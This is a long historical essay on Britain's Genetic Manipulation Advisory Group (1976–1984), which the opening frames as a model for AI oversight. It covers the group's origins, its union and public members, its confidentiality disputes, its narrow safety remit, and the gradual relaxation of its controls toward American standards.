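# The UK Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group (1976–1984) as a model for AI oversight

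## Why Britain created the group, who sat on it and what it could do

The Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group (GMAG) was a British government committee that assessed the safety of genetic engineering experiments between 1976 and 1984. Laboratories described the experiments they planned, and the group advised them on precautions. Its members included scientists, employers, trade unionists and people appointed to represent the general public, whereas American rules for the same work grew out of proposals that scientists themselves had made. GMAG is a useful case for anyone asking who should oversee advanced AI, because the two countries faced the same new technology at the same time, without knowing how dangerous it was, and gave different people a say in it.

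### The experiments and the pause

Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms. In British official papers, the term for this work was "genetic manipulation". By the early 1970s biologists had enzymes that cut DNA at particular points and left ends that would stick to other DNA cut the same way. A researcher could splice a foreign gene into a plasmid, a small loop of DNA that bacteria carry and copy, and put the plasmid into a bacterium, which copied the gene as it multiplied. In 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, working in California, used the method to give one bacterium genes for resistance to two antibiotics.

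Much of the worry arose because the usual bacterium, *E. coli*, also lives in the human gut. Huzair (2020), in *Risk and regulatory culture*, traces the alarm to 1971, when the virologist Robert Pollack learned that Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford planned to combine DNA from a bacterial virus with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours. Pollack feared for laboratory workers if tumour genes got into *E. coli*. Nobody had seen such an accident or could say how likely one was. Russell (1984), in *The international politics and operational control of potentially dangerous technology*, a detailed doctoral thesis on the British system, treats this as a "low probability, high consequence" risk and stresses that the benefits were as speculative as the hazards.

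Boyer described the antibiotic experiment at a conference in June 1973, and the conference's two chairs wrote to the US National Academy of Sciences asking for a study of the dangers. Berg and ten colleagues followed with an open letter in July 1974. According to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025), the letter asked scientists everywhere to hold off voluntarily from experiments that might give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and from experiments that put DNA from animal viruses into plasmids or into viruses that infect bacteria. It also asked for care with other animal DNA, an advisory committee at the US National Institutes of Health and an international meeting. That same month, Britain's Medical Research Council, which funded much of the relevant science, sent its laboratory directors confidential letters that in effect turned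 the voluntary pause into a ban.

The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, with about 150 scientists, sixteen reporters and a handful of lawyers. The organisers drafted a statement on the last night, and the participants voted on it piece by piece in the morning. They agreed to keep a few types of experiment off limits but to end the moratorium for most work, provided that laboratories used containment, meaning precautions that keep organisms from escaping. Containment can be physical (equipment and working practice) or biological (organisms disabled so that they cannot survive outside the laboratory).

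### A question of safety at work

Britain already had an approach to workplace safety that could be applied to this kind of problem. In May 1970 the government had appointed a committee on health and safety at work under Lord Robens, a trade unionist and Labour politician. Its report, published in June 1972, a year before Boyer's announcement, opened by stating that about 1,000 people were killed at work every year and half a million were injured. Robens blamed apathy among employers and employees, and thought that thick rulebooks made it worse. As Huzair describes it, the remedy was to make the people in each workplace responsible for managing risk, while government, industry and unions worked out the general framework together. One chapter dealt with universities and research institutes, which the older factory laws had left out.

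Parliament turned much of this into the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which gave every employer a general duty to protect people so far as was "reasonably practicable". Taylor, writing as an official of the inspectorate in *Regulatory Oversight of the Use of Genetically Modified Organisms*, explains the phrase as going as far as cost, trouble and time allow, in proportion to the risk. The Act also created two bodies. The Health and Safety Commission (HSC) proposed rules, and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) inspected workplaces and enforced the law. The minister drew the HSC's members from the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions; the Confederation of British Industry (CBI), which represents employers; and local authorities. The HSC came into being on 31 July 1974, twelve days after *Nature* printed the Berg letter, so the unions already had a place in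 British safety policy and did not have to fight for one over genetics.

They also had a recent example of an infection escaping from a laboratory. On 28 February 1973 a technician at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine watched a colleague harvest smallpox virus. She worked in the laboratory next door, according to the health minister in Hansard (1973), the record of parliamentary debates. She fell ill on 11 March. Five days later a hospital admitted her to an open ward with suspected meningitis or glandular fever, and she spent a week there before anyone suspected smallpox. By then she had infected a married couple who were visiting the patient in the next bed. The authorities took another twelve days to trace them, according to the inquiry findings that Barbara Castle, by then the responsible minister, gave in Hansard (1974). The couple died, but the technician recovered.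 Luck played a large part in limiting the damage. The technician was diagnosed only because her worried superior took a skin sample during visiting hours, and a social worker who had read about the case in the newspapers connected the couple to it.

The new Act and the unions' place in it seem to explain the British emphasis on laboratory workers better than this accident does. Huzair argues that the accident, coming after Robens, led British experts to see laboratories as a danger to their staff, while Americans worried about epidemics. But the two people who died were hospital visitors, and the germ had spread from a laboratory bench to the public. Russell claims only that the outbreak explains the speed of what followed. Castle published the inquiry report on 18 June 1974, a month before the Berg letter, and a working party under Sir George Godber, a former chief medical officer, was already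 considering how laboratories should handle dangerous pathogens. When the letter arrived, officials had been discussing escaped organisms for over a year.

### Two reports and a rival paper

Britain announced an inquiry a week after the letter. Lord Ashby, a botanist and the Master of Clare College, Cambridge, chaired it, and its members were senior scientists working for the Advisory Board for the Research Councils, which promoted research. They were asked to assess the potential benefits and hazards. In November, Ashby (1974) wrote to Berg that the group agreed the pause had been valuable and saw two ways to reduce the hazard: the containment that laboratories already used for dangerous pathogens, and "disarming the bug" with mutations that would stop it living in humans.

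Ashby's report came out in January 1975, in time to influence Asilomar. It recommended that the work continue under rigorous safeguards, with a code of practice, a central advisory service, training, and a biological safety officer in each laboratory. The education minister, Fred Mulley, said in Hansard (1975) that Ashby's group thought a statutory system of control would be "unreasonably difficult" to introduce. According to Russell, the group had overlooked the new Health and Safety at Work Act.

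Russell also criticises the report on other grounds, mostly with reason. Only a few scientists in the world were then doing recombinant DNA work, so the "experts" who gave evidence were mostly people hoping to start. Ashby's group never ranked experiments by risk, and it left the precautions for each one to the local safety officer without saying what that officer ought to know. Ashby had produced the report in five months, though, and offered it as a paper for discussion. Little public discussion followed. Dixon (1975), in *Tailored genes*, found a few seconds of television news and a single sensational headline, and the comments that reached Mulley came mainly from scientific bodies.

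In August 1975 Mulley set up a second working party to write the code of practice and design the advisory service. Its chairman was Sir Robert Williams, a bacteriologist who directed the Public Health Laboratory Service and had sat on both the Ashby and Godber groups. Again there were no union members. When challenged on this in December, Mulley said that a small expert group representing no particular interests was the best way to tackle the problem, but promised that the unions would be consulted (Hansard, 1975). The Association of Scientific, Technical and Managerial Staffs (ASTMS), a union with members in laboratories, had already picked up the issue from a member who was a biochemist with American contacts. The union was used to going to court after injuries, and this was a chance to help prevent them. ASTMS pressed Williams for a central committee with union seats.

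The Williams report, published in August 1976, set out four categories of physical containment, from I (the lightest) to IV (the strictest). Even category I was to be at least as strict as the precautions for common pathogens. A central group would judge each proposed experiment on its own facts, rather than follow a list drawn up in advance of which experiments belonged in which category. It would build up a body of "case law", so that its judgements could change as knowledge did. The working party wanted laypeople on the group because, in words Russell quotes, it had to "command the respect of the public as well as of the scientific community". The case for including them rested on trust, rather than on any claim that they would be better than scientists at spotting hazards.

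Williams differed from Ashby on the law. The plan had two layers, according to Mulley's account in Hansard (1976). Laboratories were to do experiments only with the knowledge *and agreement* of the central group, an arrangement that would be voluntary at first. Regulations under the 1974 Act would then require them to notify the group before starting, but not to follow its advice. The government put off any decision on wider statutory control until it had some experience.

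The HSC then nearly upset the plan. The government had held back the Williams report for three months so that the HSC could publish draft regulations on the same day. The draft required notice of all work intended or likely to change an organism's genetic make-up. Geneticists pointed out that this covered tools they had used for years. Read literally, it also covered making yoghurt, spraying roses with pesticide, and having children. Roger Lewin reported in *New Scientist*, in a passage that Huzair reprints, that "gloom, anger and fear" had settled over the country's genetic manipulators.

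Besides the bad drafting, the scientists objected that laboratories would report to the HSE, with GMAG as its adviser, which would break the direct link between laboratory and group that Williams had wanted. Lewin saw this as a turf war between the education department, which was to run GMAG, and the employment department, which backed the HSC. Huzair calls the two documents "very much opposed", which overstates the difference, since Williams had asked for notification regulations. The dispute was over what counted as genetic manipulation and who should receive the forms. Russell thinks the scientists over-reacted to what was only a consultation paper. Still, the dispute delayed the regulations. The HSC settled on a workable definition only after asking GMAG for advice, and the regulations came into force on 1 August 1978, some twenty months after the group first met.

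### Nineteen seats

GMAG's terms of reference, which Shirley Williams (Mulley's successor, and no relation of the working party's chairman in this story) gave in Hansard (1976), had six heads. The group was to:

1. advise people doing genetic manipulation, including work on animals and plants, and "others concerned";
2. keep the risks and precautions under continuing assessment, new techniques included;
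3. stay in contact with government departments, the HSE and the separate group on dangerous pathogens;
4. keep records of containment facilities and of the qualifications of biological safety officers;
5. make advice available on general safety matters such as health monitoring and staff training;
6. report at least once a year.

There is no power in that list to license an experiment, forbid one or punish anybody.

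Huzair counts nineteen members: eight scientific and medical experts, four representatives of the public interest, four TUC nominees, two members from the CBI and one representing the heads of universities. Russell also counts nineteen, but includes the chairman and leaves out the universities' seat. The experts were a minority on either count, and this was deliberate. Shirley Williams later recalled being wary of appointing too many of the scientists who did this work, because there were so few of them that they would in effect have regulated themselves.

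Although only a minority of the group's seats were reserved for scientists, nine of the first thirteen members, announced by the minister on 8 December 1976, worked in laboratories, university science departments or hospitals. The other four were the chairman, Sir Gordon Wolstenholme, who directed the CIBA Foundation; a production director at the drug company Beechams; the director of the Nuffield Foundation; and a former vice-chancellor of the University of London. The minister was still consulting about the employee members and had not yet named them.

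The appointment process was the group's weak point. The TUC and industry put forward names, but the education department made every appointment, and it chose the public-interest members without publishing any criteria. The Association of University Teachers wanted a seat but could not get TUC backing. The sharpest dispute came after two years, when the department wrote to Jerome Ravetz asking him to stand down to "ensure the balance and continuity" of the group. Ravetz, a historian and philosopher of science at Leeds, had been one of the most active public-interest members and a critic of control policy in general. Two of the other three public-interest members already wanted to leave, so removing him left only one of the original four. Russell observes that laypeople needed a good while to learn the technical side of the work, so it is hard to see how this served continuity. Public-interest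 members held their seats at the pleasure of a department whose job was to promote science, which left them in a weaker position than members with the TUC behind them.

The Dangerous Pathogens Advisory Group, which grew out of Godber's work, advised on known germs. Unlike GMAG, it consisted only of experts, on the theory that laboratory staff would trust them. In February 1976 its inspector visited a smallpox laboratory at Birmingham University that had no airlock, shower or changing facilities. The inspector let this pass because he trusted the reputation of the virologist in charge, and spent most of the visit talking about smallpox research. In August 1978 a photographer who worked at the university caught smallpox and died. The government later reformed the pathogens group, partly on GMAG's model, and included union members. It is impossible to know whether a trade unionist on the committee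 would have saved the photographer, but the inspection failed because the inspector deferred to a colleague, and outside members are at least a plausible remedy for that.

### From the bench to the inspector's visit

In 1977, a university biochemist who wanted to put a piece of animal DNA into *E. coli* was not yet legally required to notify anyone. The biochemist would work out the precautions with the laboratory's biological safety officer and send GMAG a description of the experiment. GMAG would consider the experiment, the laboratory's facilities, and the experience and training of the researchers, technicians and safety officer, then assign one of the four categories. It could allow a lower category if the biochemist proposed to use a disabled strain of the bacterium or very pure DNA, but it decided this case by case. GMAG would then send its advice to the laboratory and keep a record.

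By mid-February 1978 GMAG had received 102 proposals from twenty-seven centres, including industrial laboratories. That was about seven a month, which one committee could handle. Thirty-one of the proposals fell into Category I, forty into Category II, twenty-seven into Category III and four into Category IV.

From August 1978 the law required the same biochemist to notify both the HSE and GMAG. The regulations extended the legal meaning of "work" to cover research students and the self-employed, and they applied to private companies as fully as to universities, whereas the American guidelines of the time bound only government-funded research. The Press' *New rules for genetic biologists* (1978) quoted the Edinburgh geneticist John Fincham on the new regime. He said scientists were dealing with "the unknown", though the chances of an accident were "pretty remote".

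GMAG still assessed the proposal, now with HSE representatives attending its meetings. Work in Categories I and II could then begin. For Categories III and IV, which had made up three in ten of the voluntary proposals, the HSE had to inspect the laboratory first, and GMAG members often went along. Inspectors interviewed the local safety committee and the employees' representatives as well as the scientists, and encouraged them to keep watch afterwards. By January 1979 the HSE had three specialist inspectors for this work and could call on its wider staff.

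The controls had gaps. A researcher cleared for Category II could change the experiment into one that belonged in Category III without telling anyone, and no inspector would have seen the laboratory. The HSE replied that this would take an unlikely degree of irresponsibility, that it could visit unannounced, and that scientists have to publish their results eventually. The last point is fair for a university but much less reassuring for a company. There was also no formal provision for regular return visits. The regulations covered only the making of recombinant organisms, not the use of the products, which GMAG assumed the general duties in the 1974 Act would cover.

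The biggest gap in GMAG's formal powers was that no regulation required anyone to follow its advice. GMAG had even been told to attach a disclaimer to the advice, for fear that the Secretary of State could be held legally liable, although its members were willing to stand by it in court. Employers already had a general duty to do what was reasonably practicable, but the technology was so new that no one outside the field could say what that meant until GMAG set it out in its guidance. Taylor explains that once laboratories had to notify their work, HSE inspectors could use the guidance on site visits to judge whether a laboratory was complying with the Act. A laboratory that ignored the guidance therefore risked prosecution by the HSE for breaking the Act.

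Russell reports a belief that, if something went wrong, the courts would probably ask why a laboratory had not taken the group's advice. That was a prediction, and the difficulties in prosecuting the University of Birmingham over the smallpox death suggested that legal sanctions would be hard to apply. As deterrents, Russell puts more weight on publicity and the prospect of a public inquiry, which no university or company would want.

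## What union and public members were kept from seeing and discussing

Publicity could deter a careless laboratory only if someone outside it knew what it was doing. In GMAG's first months, all nineteen members, including four nominated by the unions, could read every proposal. Companies disliked this and wanted a way to submit plans without showing them to every member, which led to a dispute over how much the union members could see.

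### What the companies feared

Russell reports that one of industry's worries was about patents. An invention generally has to be new when the inventor files for a patent, so a firm that described its experiment to a committee might lose its right to one. Whale (1977), in an American document of the same year, *Memorandum on Disclosure of Confidential Information Under Recombinant DNA Statute*, pointed out that a laboratory would have to hand over its plan before the work began, and so before anyone could reasonably tell what in it might be patentable. American law gave inventors a year to file after a public disclosure, but many other important countries gave them no time at all. Whale thought universities had practically the same interest in this as companies did.

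The companies also worried that rivals would see their proposals. Two GMAG members came from management and four from the unions, and any of the six might have connections with a competing firm. The first list of members, in Hansard (1976), included a production director at Beechams and a scientist from the laboratories of ICI, the chemical company. Another drug company that sent in a proposal would have shown it to two possible competitors. Every member had signed the Official Secrets Act, the law against leaking official information, but the Act seemed to offer companies little protection because it dealt with government property.

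The chairman, Sir Gordon Wolstenholme, gave the problem to a subcommittee of fourteen, nearly three-quarters of the group. The union nominees accepted that companies had secrets to keep, but refused to sign any agreement that might compromise their duty to their own members. The opposing risk was that multinational companies would take their research abroad. Russell's sources for this include evidence that John Maddox, a former editor of *Nature*, gave to MPs. Maddox sat on GMAG as a public-interest member, so industry members were not the only ones to raise the matter.

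Some companies did move research out of the Netherlands. Around 1981, when Dutch firms were complaining about administrative checks on their research, Unilever moved some projects to Belgium and Gist-Brocades shifted some resources to its laboratories in Britain. Britain had loosened its controls by then, so the Dutch case is weak evidence of what companies would have done in 1977.

### The procedure of December 1977

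On 16 December 1977 GMAG adopted a special procedure for commercially sensitive proposals, for a six-month trial. Anyone submitting a proposal could ask for it to be treated this way, and the chairman decided whether to agree. GMAG asked all its members whether any other interests would affect their judgement. Those with a conflict had to withdraw from the discussion and received no information about the proposal. The rest had to sign a declaration of confidentiality before seeing the proposal, and could disclose information about it only with the proposer's permission.

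GMAG also obtained an assurance that submitting a proposal would not in itself count as prior disclosure under patent law. This removed much of the worry about patents, but there was still a fear that a member would pass information on.

The four TUC nominees abstained when the group voted on the procedure, and they did not sign. In January 1978 Arthur Lewis, a Labour MP, asked Shirley Williams, the education minister, by what authority Wolstenholme had "banned" TUC representatives from the group. Williams replied in writing that GMAG itself had adopted the procedure and would review it before the six months were up, and that the full group would go on considering most proposals. She said that the TUC nominees had "not so far signed" and that she had heard nothing from the TUC about it (Hansard, 1978).

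Lewis had his facts wrong. Nobody had removed the union nominees from GMAG, and the procedure applied to every member. But the minister did not mention why the nominees had refused to sign. A nominee who learned from a sensitive proposal that a company was putting its technicians at risk would have needed the company's permission to warn them. Agreeing to that would have come close to giving up the job of speaking for employees. Russell says that GMAG made allowance for the unions' concerns, presumably by letting members who would not sign keep their seats and withholding only the sensitive papers from them. Still, GMAG knew of the unions' objection when it set the condition.

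### A company proposal, seat by seat

Suppose that in the spring of 1978 a drug company proposed to put the gene for a human hormone into *E. coli* and asked for special handling, and the chairman agreed. The four TUC nominees had not signed a confidentiality agreement, so they would not have seen the proposal. If the two industry members worked for possible competitors, they would have withdrawn too, leaving thirteen of the nineteen members to consider it.

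Eight of those thirteen were the scientific and medical experts, so they held 62 per cent of the seats for this proposal, compared with 42 per cent in the full group. Even if the industry members had no conflict and stayed, the experts would have held eight of fifteen seats. These numbers are rough, because an expert who advised a rival firm would also have had to withdraw. But on the proposals that companies most wanted to keep confidential, the procedure was likely to give the experts the majority that Shirley Williams had meant to deny them.

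The company's own staff did not depend entirely on GMAG, because from August 1978 their representatives could speak to the HSE inspectors who visited before any work in Categories III and IV began. Categories I and II required no such visit, so the union nominees' absence probably mattered more there.

### After the six months

The trial should have ended in June 1978, but GMAG kept the procedure going. After a year of using it, the group conceded in its second annual report that the procedure was "not ideal". Industry had asked for the procedure, and GMAG said that companies had shown reasonable goodwill. The group also said that it could still consider proposals "in spite of the diminished number of members present".

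The House of Commons Select Committee on Science and Technology was less satisfied. A subcommittee took evidence in the winter of 1978–79, when only a few proposals had gone through the procedure. The MPs pressed both Shirley Williams and GMAG's second chairman, Sir William Henderson, on whether the procedure weakened the safety assessment. They concluded that it was possibly unsound for such an important group to have "apparently first and second class members". Williams defended the compromise as "probably the furthest any country has gone" in trying to regulate private research in such a commercial field.

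Russell sides with Williams, and he is right on the main point. Most countries relied on companies to come forward voluntarily, while Britain required every company to submit its plans to a committee and an inspectorate, even if part of the committee had to leave the room. Russell also argues that the union members were unlikely to assess the technical details anyway, and could at least guarantee that somebody had assessed them. This argument is much weaker, because people who have received no information about a proposal cannot guarantee much about it. And if laypeople were there to win the public's respect for GMAG's decisions, it is hard to see how they could do so for decisions they had no part in.

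The procedure also failed to win industry over to a mixed committee. The Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry told the MPs that only Britain made companies disclose their plans, and that this put British workers at a "grave disadvantage". It wanted a new group run by the HSE to take over GMAG's technical work, and ICI made a similar request. Both admitted that GMAG dealt with their submissions quickly.

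The smallpox death at Birmingham University in 1978 gives some idea of what a union might do with a confidential document. ASTMS, the union that had lobbied for seats on GMAG, published its copy of the confidential report on the outbreak, and details of the failed inspection came out only then. The authorities considered prosecuting the union under the Official Secrets Act but did not, and the report was later published officially. On balance, the episode helps the unions' case more than industry's. A company could take it as proof that unions leak, but the report contained a public body's failings, not a firm's trade secrets, and the public had good reason to want to know about them.

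### The wider secrecy rules

GMAG's members had a general duty of secrecy in addition to the restrictions on commercial information. According to Huzair, the Official Secrets Act bound them until July 1978, when the group gained full legal status. After that they came under section 28 of the Health and Safety at Work Act, which allowed them to disclose the group's business if health was at risk.

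This exception was close to what the unions needed. If it also covered sensitive company proposals, it should have removed much of their objection to signing. But the MPs were still complaining about two classes of member in 1979, so the change in the law does not seem to have settled the dispute.

Outsiders could learn something about GMAG's work from its annual reports and the notes on its procedures that it sent to laboratories. Some members reported back to the organisations they represented, and Wolstenholme tended to wait while the unions consulted their people. GMAG also held a public meeting in December 1978, which was attended mostly by scientists and which Russell calls "rather ineffectual". Russell quotes Susan Wright, a historian of genetic engineering policy, who thought the British committees did not offer "even an illusion of openness", but considers GMAG a little more open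 than the rest.

Some scientists also found GMAG closed. In April 1979, at an international conference at Wye College in Kent, the geneticist Robert Pritchard said he had been impressed by the dialogue about genetic engineering in the United States and that Britain had no mechanism for one. He did not know how GMAG reached its decisions, because it did so "with all the openness of a papal enclave" (presumably he meant a conclave, the locked meeting at which cardinals elect a pope). The conference organisers had themselves planned to keep journalists out, but changed their minds at the last minute and admitted three.

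Pritchard's complaint points to a practical fault in the system. GMAG was meant to work by case law, which helps people only if they can read earlier decisions and the reasons for them. A researcher who could not find out why GMAG had put a similar experiment in Category III had to rely on the group's general notes or send in a proposal and wait.

Some of the secrecy arose because the British system covered industry. Russell observes that most people in the system would probably not have welcomed wider public involvement, because the work included discussing company plans. The American committee could meet in public more easily, since the guidelines it worked on did not bind private firms. But the coverage of industry does not explain the secrecy about university experiments, which the scientists hoped to publish anyway.

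The habits of British government probably explain more of it. When Russell wrote to the health department to ask for a briefing for his thesis, he had not told it whom he had already seen. The department nevertheless suggested that it could probably add nothing to what he had heard from the education department and the Medical Research Council. MPs suspected collusion when they noticed that the education department's written evidence referred to what other departments had said in theirs. An official answered that the departments had only been trying to give the most helpful description they could.

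### Merit and social consequences

GMAG had decided not to consider some subjects, even when union and public members saw all the papers. In late 1978 Arthur Palmer, who chaired the Select Committee's inquiry, said he found it "very surprising" that nobody had asked GMAG to consider the wider aspects of the new science. Mark Richmond, a Bristol bacteriologist who led GMAG's delegation that day, replied that the members had agreed early on not to address the scientific merit of proposals or "the social ramifications of the science". *New Scientist*, which Huzair quotes, reported that the MPs were "visibly shaken".

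Palmer attributed the omission to the government, and Richmond attributed it to the group. Both had a point, because GMAG's terms of reference covered only risks, precautions and advice on safety, but did not forbid it to raise anything else.

Huzair suggests that the unions' central role and Britain's closed policymaking kept attention on laboratory workers' safety. The unions can hardly have been the main cause, because the minister published the terms of reference before she had appointed any employee members. Scientists had been narrowing the subject for some time. Lord Ashby's 1975 report mentioned biological warfare as a hazard but declined to discuss it on the grounds that it was outside the remit. Russell points out that the remit was simply worded as "hazards". At Asilomar, a letter from the campaign group Science for the People was circulated but never discussed.

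There were good reasons for a narrow remit. Laboratories had to notify GMAG under a safety law, which gave no grounds for judging an experiment's scientific merit. Research councils could already do that when they awarded grants. Companies that were reluctant to show their plans to a committee on containment would have been much more reluctant if it could also rule on whether the product was good for society. Members who disagreed about genetic engineering could still agree on whether a laboratory needed an airlock. Many scientists also saw wider questions as a threat to the freedom of research. The president of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, thought one of the two reasons people questioned the work was "essentially ideological".

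It is hard to judge a risk without some view of what the risk is for. Russell argues that when a disaster is very unlikely but would be very serious, any weighing of risks against benefits is bound to be political, because people value the two differently. GMAG had to decide how much precaution was enough. Someone who thinks an experiment may lead to cheap insulin will accept more risk than someone who thinks it pointless. By leaving merit out, GMAG in practice treated every proposal as worth doing if the laboratory took the right precautions. The Ashby and Williams working parties had already made the same assumption.

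The narrow remit was hardest on the public-interest members, who had neither a laboratory nor a workforce to speak for. Jerome Ravetz, the historian and philosopher whom the education department later asked to stand down, called this kind of research "high-intensity" science and held that nobody could isolate even a small laboratory of this sort from industry, the environment and politics. If he was right, a committee that discussed only containment was leaving out much of what he was qualified to talk about. He made some of his arguments elsewhere, including in a September 1977 *New Scientist* article on the political economy of risk.

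GMAG's choice would be easier to defend if another body had taken up the questions it put aside. The Select Committee was the obvious candidate. Its interim report in 1979 had four pages of text and 263 of evidence and appendices. As Russell summarises it, the MPs were unhappy with the arrangements for industry, wanted the health department more involved and feared that controls would put British researchers at a disadvantage. Their main conclusions did not include a wider remit for GMAG. A general election cut the inquiry short, and the new government disbanded the committee.

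## How British controls loosened and came to match American ones, 1978–1984

British companies were most concerned about competition from the United States, and the CBI wanted British laboratories to work under the same precautions as American ones. Both countries had begun cautiously, but the United States started relaxing its rules in 1978, and Britain had done much the same within a few years.

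### The American committee and its rulebook

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) in October 1974, three months after the Berg letter asked for one. According to Taylor, the committee first met the day after the Asilomar conference closed and adopted the conference's provisional statement. Huzair describes the people making American policy at this stage as a close-knit group of academics that extended little beyond the scientists doing the research.

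The RAC spent 1975 turning the statement into detailed guidelines. It invited public comments in November and met in December at La Jolla, California, to decide which precautions each kind of experiment required. The two Europeans who attended were the Cambridge molecular biologist Sydney Brenner and John Tooze, who ran the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), a private association of leading scientists. The NIH issued the guidelines on 23 June 1976, two months before the Williams report came out in Britain.

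The NIH guidelines listed types of experiment and assigned each a level of physical containment, from P1 (the lightest) to P4, along with any biological containment it needed. The lead researcher could look up the precautions for a planned experiment, and a committee at the researcher's institution monitored the work. Under Britain's case-by-case review, the researcher had to wait for GMAG's advice, but GMAG could change that advice as it learned more, whereas the NIH had to revise its guidelines. The NIH thought central vetting too cumbersome for a country the size of the United States, and it feared being sued if it advised on a single experiment and something went wrong.

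The American guidelines banned a few experiments outright, which the British code never did. For permitted work, the British physical precautions were generally tougher. In Russell's comparison of the two scales, Britain had nothing as light as P1, Category I was stricter than P2, Category II was about equal to P3, and Category IV matched P4. The Americans had no equivalent of Category III.

The NIH guidelines bound only researchers funded by the NIH or by other government agencies that had agreed to apply them. Compliance was voluntary for companies. The main penalty was the loss of a grant, and some researchers broke the rules. In 1977 the journalist Nicholas Wade reported that a group at the University of California, San Francisco, had cloned the rat insulin gene using a plasmid that the NIH's director had not yet certified. The group repeated the work with a certified plasmid and finished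 only three weeks after certification. Russell considers this less a danger than an unfair advantage over rivals who had waited. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, cites a breach in the San Francisco insulin work as a reason to doubt that anyone was effectively regulating the commercial races.

In 1977 members of Congress introduced sixteen bills to regulate the research. Many scientists could accept the government's bill, which at first did little more than extend the guidelines to everyone. Then amendments raised the maximum fine from $5,000 to $50,000 a day, and other bills would have let local governments impose stricter rules. Scientists, already alarmed by local disputes such as the one in Cambridge, Massachusetts, lobbied hard against the bills. None passed, and the attempt to legislate was over by 1979.

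From around the start of 1979, at least a fifth of the RAC's members had to know about law, public attitudes, public or occupational health, professional conduct or related fields. Russell credits GMAG's example for this broader membership. But the Americans chose these members for their knowledge, and did not give unions and employers blocks of seats like those they had on GMAG.

### The Americans relax first

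By then the NIH had already loosened its guidelines, with encouragement from Europe. In November 1977 EMBO's advisory committee on recombinant DNA recommended much lighter containment, especially for work with *E. coli* K12, the weakened laboratory strain. Tooze presented this recommendation at an NIH hearing in Washington the following month. According to Cassata and de Chadarevian, EMBO also had leverage because some experiments that still needed P4 containment in the United States could already go ahead in France under lighter precautions, so Americans could see themselves falling behind.

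The NIH agreed to a joint workshop on viral DNA, held at Ascot in January 1978. The virologists concluded that cloning a virus's DNA in bacteria was no more dangerous than handling the virus itself, and usually less so. Nobody officially invited GMAG, although the meeting was in England. Tooze later recalled, in a history published by EMBO, that the Americans had come "anxious to use this as a way of dismantling where they'd got themselves". In December 1978 the NIH issued new guidelines that included most of the workshop's advice and shifted the burden of proof towards people who wanted special precautions.

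### Brenner's arithmetic

GMAG was meanwhile working on a different way to decide how much containment an experiment needed. Brenner proposed it, several subcommittees developed it, and GMAG published it in *Nature* on 9 November 1978 and asked for comments. The group would still judge each experiment separately, but it would now score the risk, using measured values where they existed and theoretical ones elsewhere.

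An HSE specialist, Cottam, in *Risk Assessment and Control in Biotechnology*, sets out the method as GMAG's successor later used it. The assessor gives a value to each of three factors:

- **access**, the probability that the organism will colonise a human body;
- **expression**, the known or expected level at which the inserted gene will work inside the organism;
- **damage**, the harm that the gene's product could do to health.

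The values are negative powers of ten. The assessor multiplies them together, and the product determines the containment level.

As an example with invented figures, suppose a researcher wants *E. coli* to make a human hormone. The strain rarely colonises people, so access is 10⁻³. The researcher wants the gene to work as well as possible, so expression is 1. A gut bacterium could not make enough of the hormone to do much harm, so damage is 10⁻⁶. The product of the three values is 10⁻⁹. If the researcher switches to a more disabled strain with an access value of 10⁻⁶, the product falls to 10⁻¹², and the experiment may qualify for lighter containment. The scheme therefore rewarded biological containment, which the Williams code had left GMAG to weigh case by case. A researcher who disagreed with the result could also see which of the three values to dispute.

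Many of the values had to be informed guesses, however, and multiplying them also multiplied their errors. If all three values were ten times too low, the product would be a thousand times too low. The University of York later dropped the Brenner scheme from its safety guidance because in many cases it did not reliably indicate the containment required. But the guidance links this problem particularly to newer and more complex modifications, so it does not prove that the scheme worked badly for the simpler experiments of 1978.

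GMAG hoped that other European countries would adopt the scheme instead of the NIH rules. They were unenthusiastic, and EMBO's committee advised against it even though Brenner was a member. In Britain, the unions remained committed to GMAG's controls, but the CBI rejected the scheme and pressed for parity with the NIH. British scientists feared overzealous safety committees, delays and extra costs. In the accounts by Huzair and by Cassata and de Chadarevian, these objections were mostly about expense and differing from the American rules, rather than about whether access, expression and damage were the right things to measure.

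GMAG adopted the scheme anyway. By March 1979, its criteria for categorising experiments were very close to those in the NIH guidelines, so Britain was still using its own method but reaching roughly the same results as the United States.

### A new chairman, then a new government

Sir William Henderson became GMAG's chairman in January 1979 and promised scientists fewer delays. His predecessor had usually given the union nominees time to consult their members, but Henderson refused to. The nominees kept their seats but now had to respond to a proposed change before they could find out what laboratory staff thought of it. The new criteria followed within three months.

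From 1 to 4 April, the Royal Society and an international scientific committee held their conference at Wye College. Stanley Cohen and James Watson attended, as did Maxine Singer, who had co-signed the first public warning in 1973. According to Huzair, who draws on the historian Susan Wright, the meeting made clear that the Americans meant to dismantle their controls and that the NIH supported this. Russell considers the meeting an attempt by many scientists to undo what they had started at Asilomar, and calls it very biased because most attendees agreed with one another and some notable scientists were absent.

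Even Robert Pritchard, who complained at Wye about GMAG's secrecy, did not support tight controls. The previous June, he had written a *Nature* editorial entitled *Recombinant DNA is safe* (1978).

The Conservatives, who favoured deregulation and saw biotechnology as a promising industry, won the general election in May 1979. Mark Carlisle, who became education minister, had said in opposition that he trusted experts and was uneasy about union members and other outsiders sitting on committees like GMAG. In office, he left GMAG's membership much as it was and handed the subject to a junior minister. The loosening had begun before the election. Henderson had already changed how GMAG worked, and the new criteria were two months old. But the change of government removed a likely source of resistance to going further.

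GMAG introduced revised guidelines on 1 January 1980 and was reviewing them again by July. The MP Frank Hooley asked whether any relaxation would need a minister's approval. The junior minister, Neil Macfarlane, did not answer directly, but said the experiments would remain subject to the Health and Safety at Work Act (Hansard, 1980). When another MP asked about containment, he again cited the Act, along with the 1978 notification regulations.

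Inspectors used GMAG's guidance to judge compliance with the Act. When GMAG relaxed the guidance, it therefore also relaxed what the law required in practice, without needing a vote in Parliament.

### The committee that replaced GMAG

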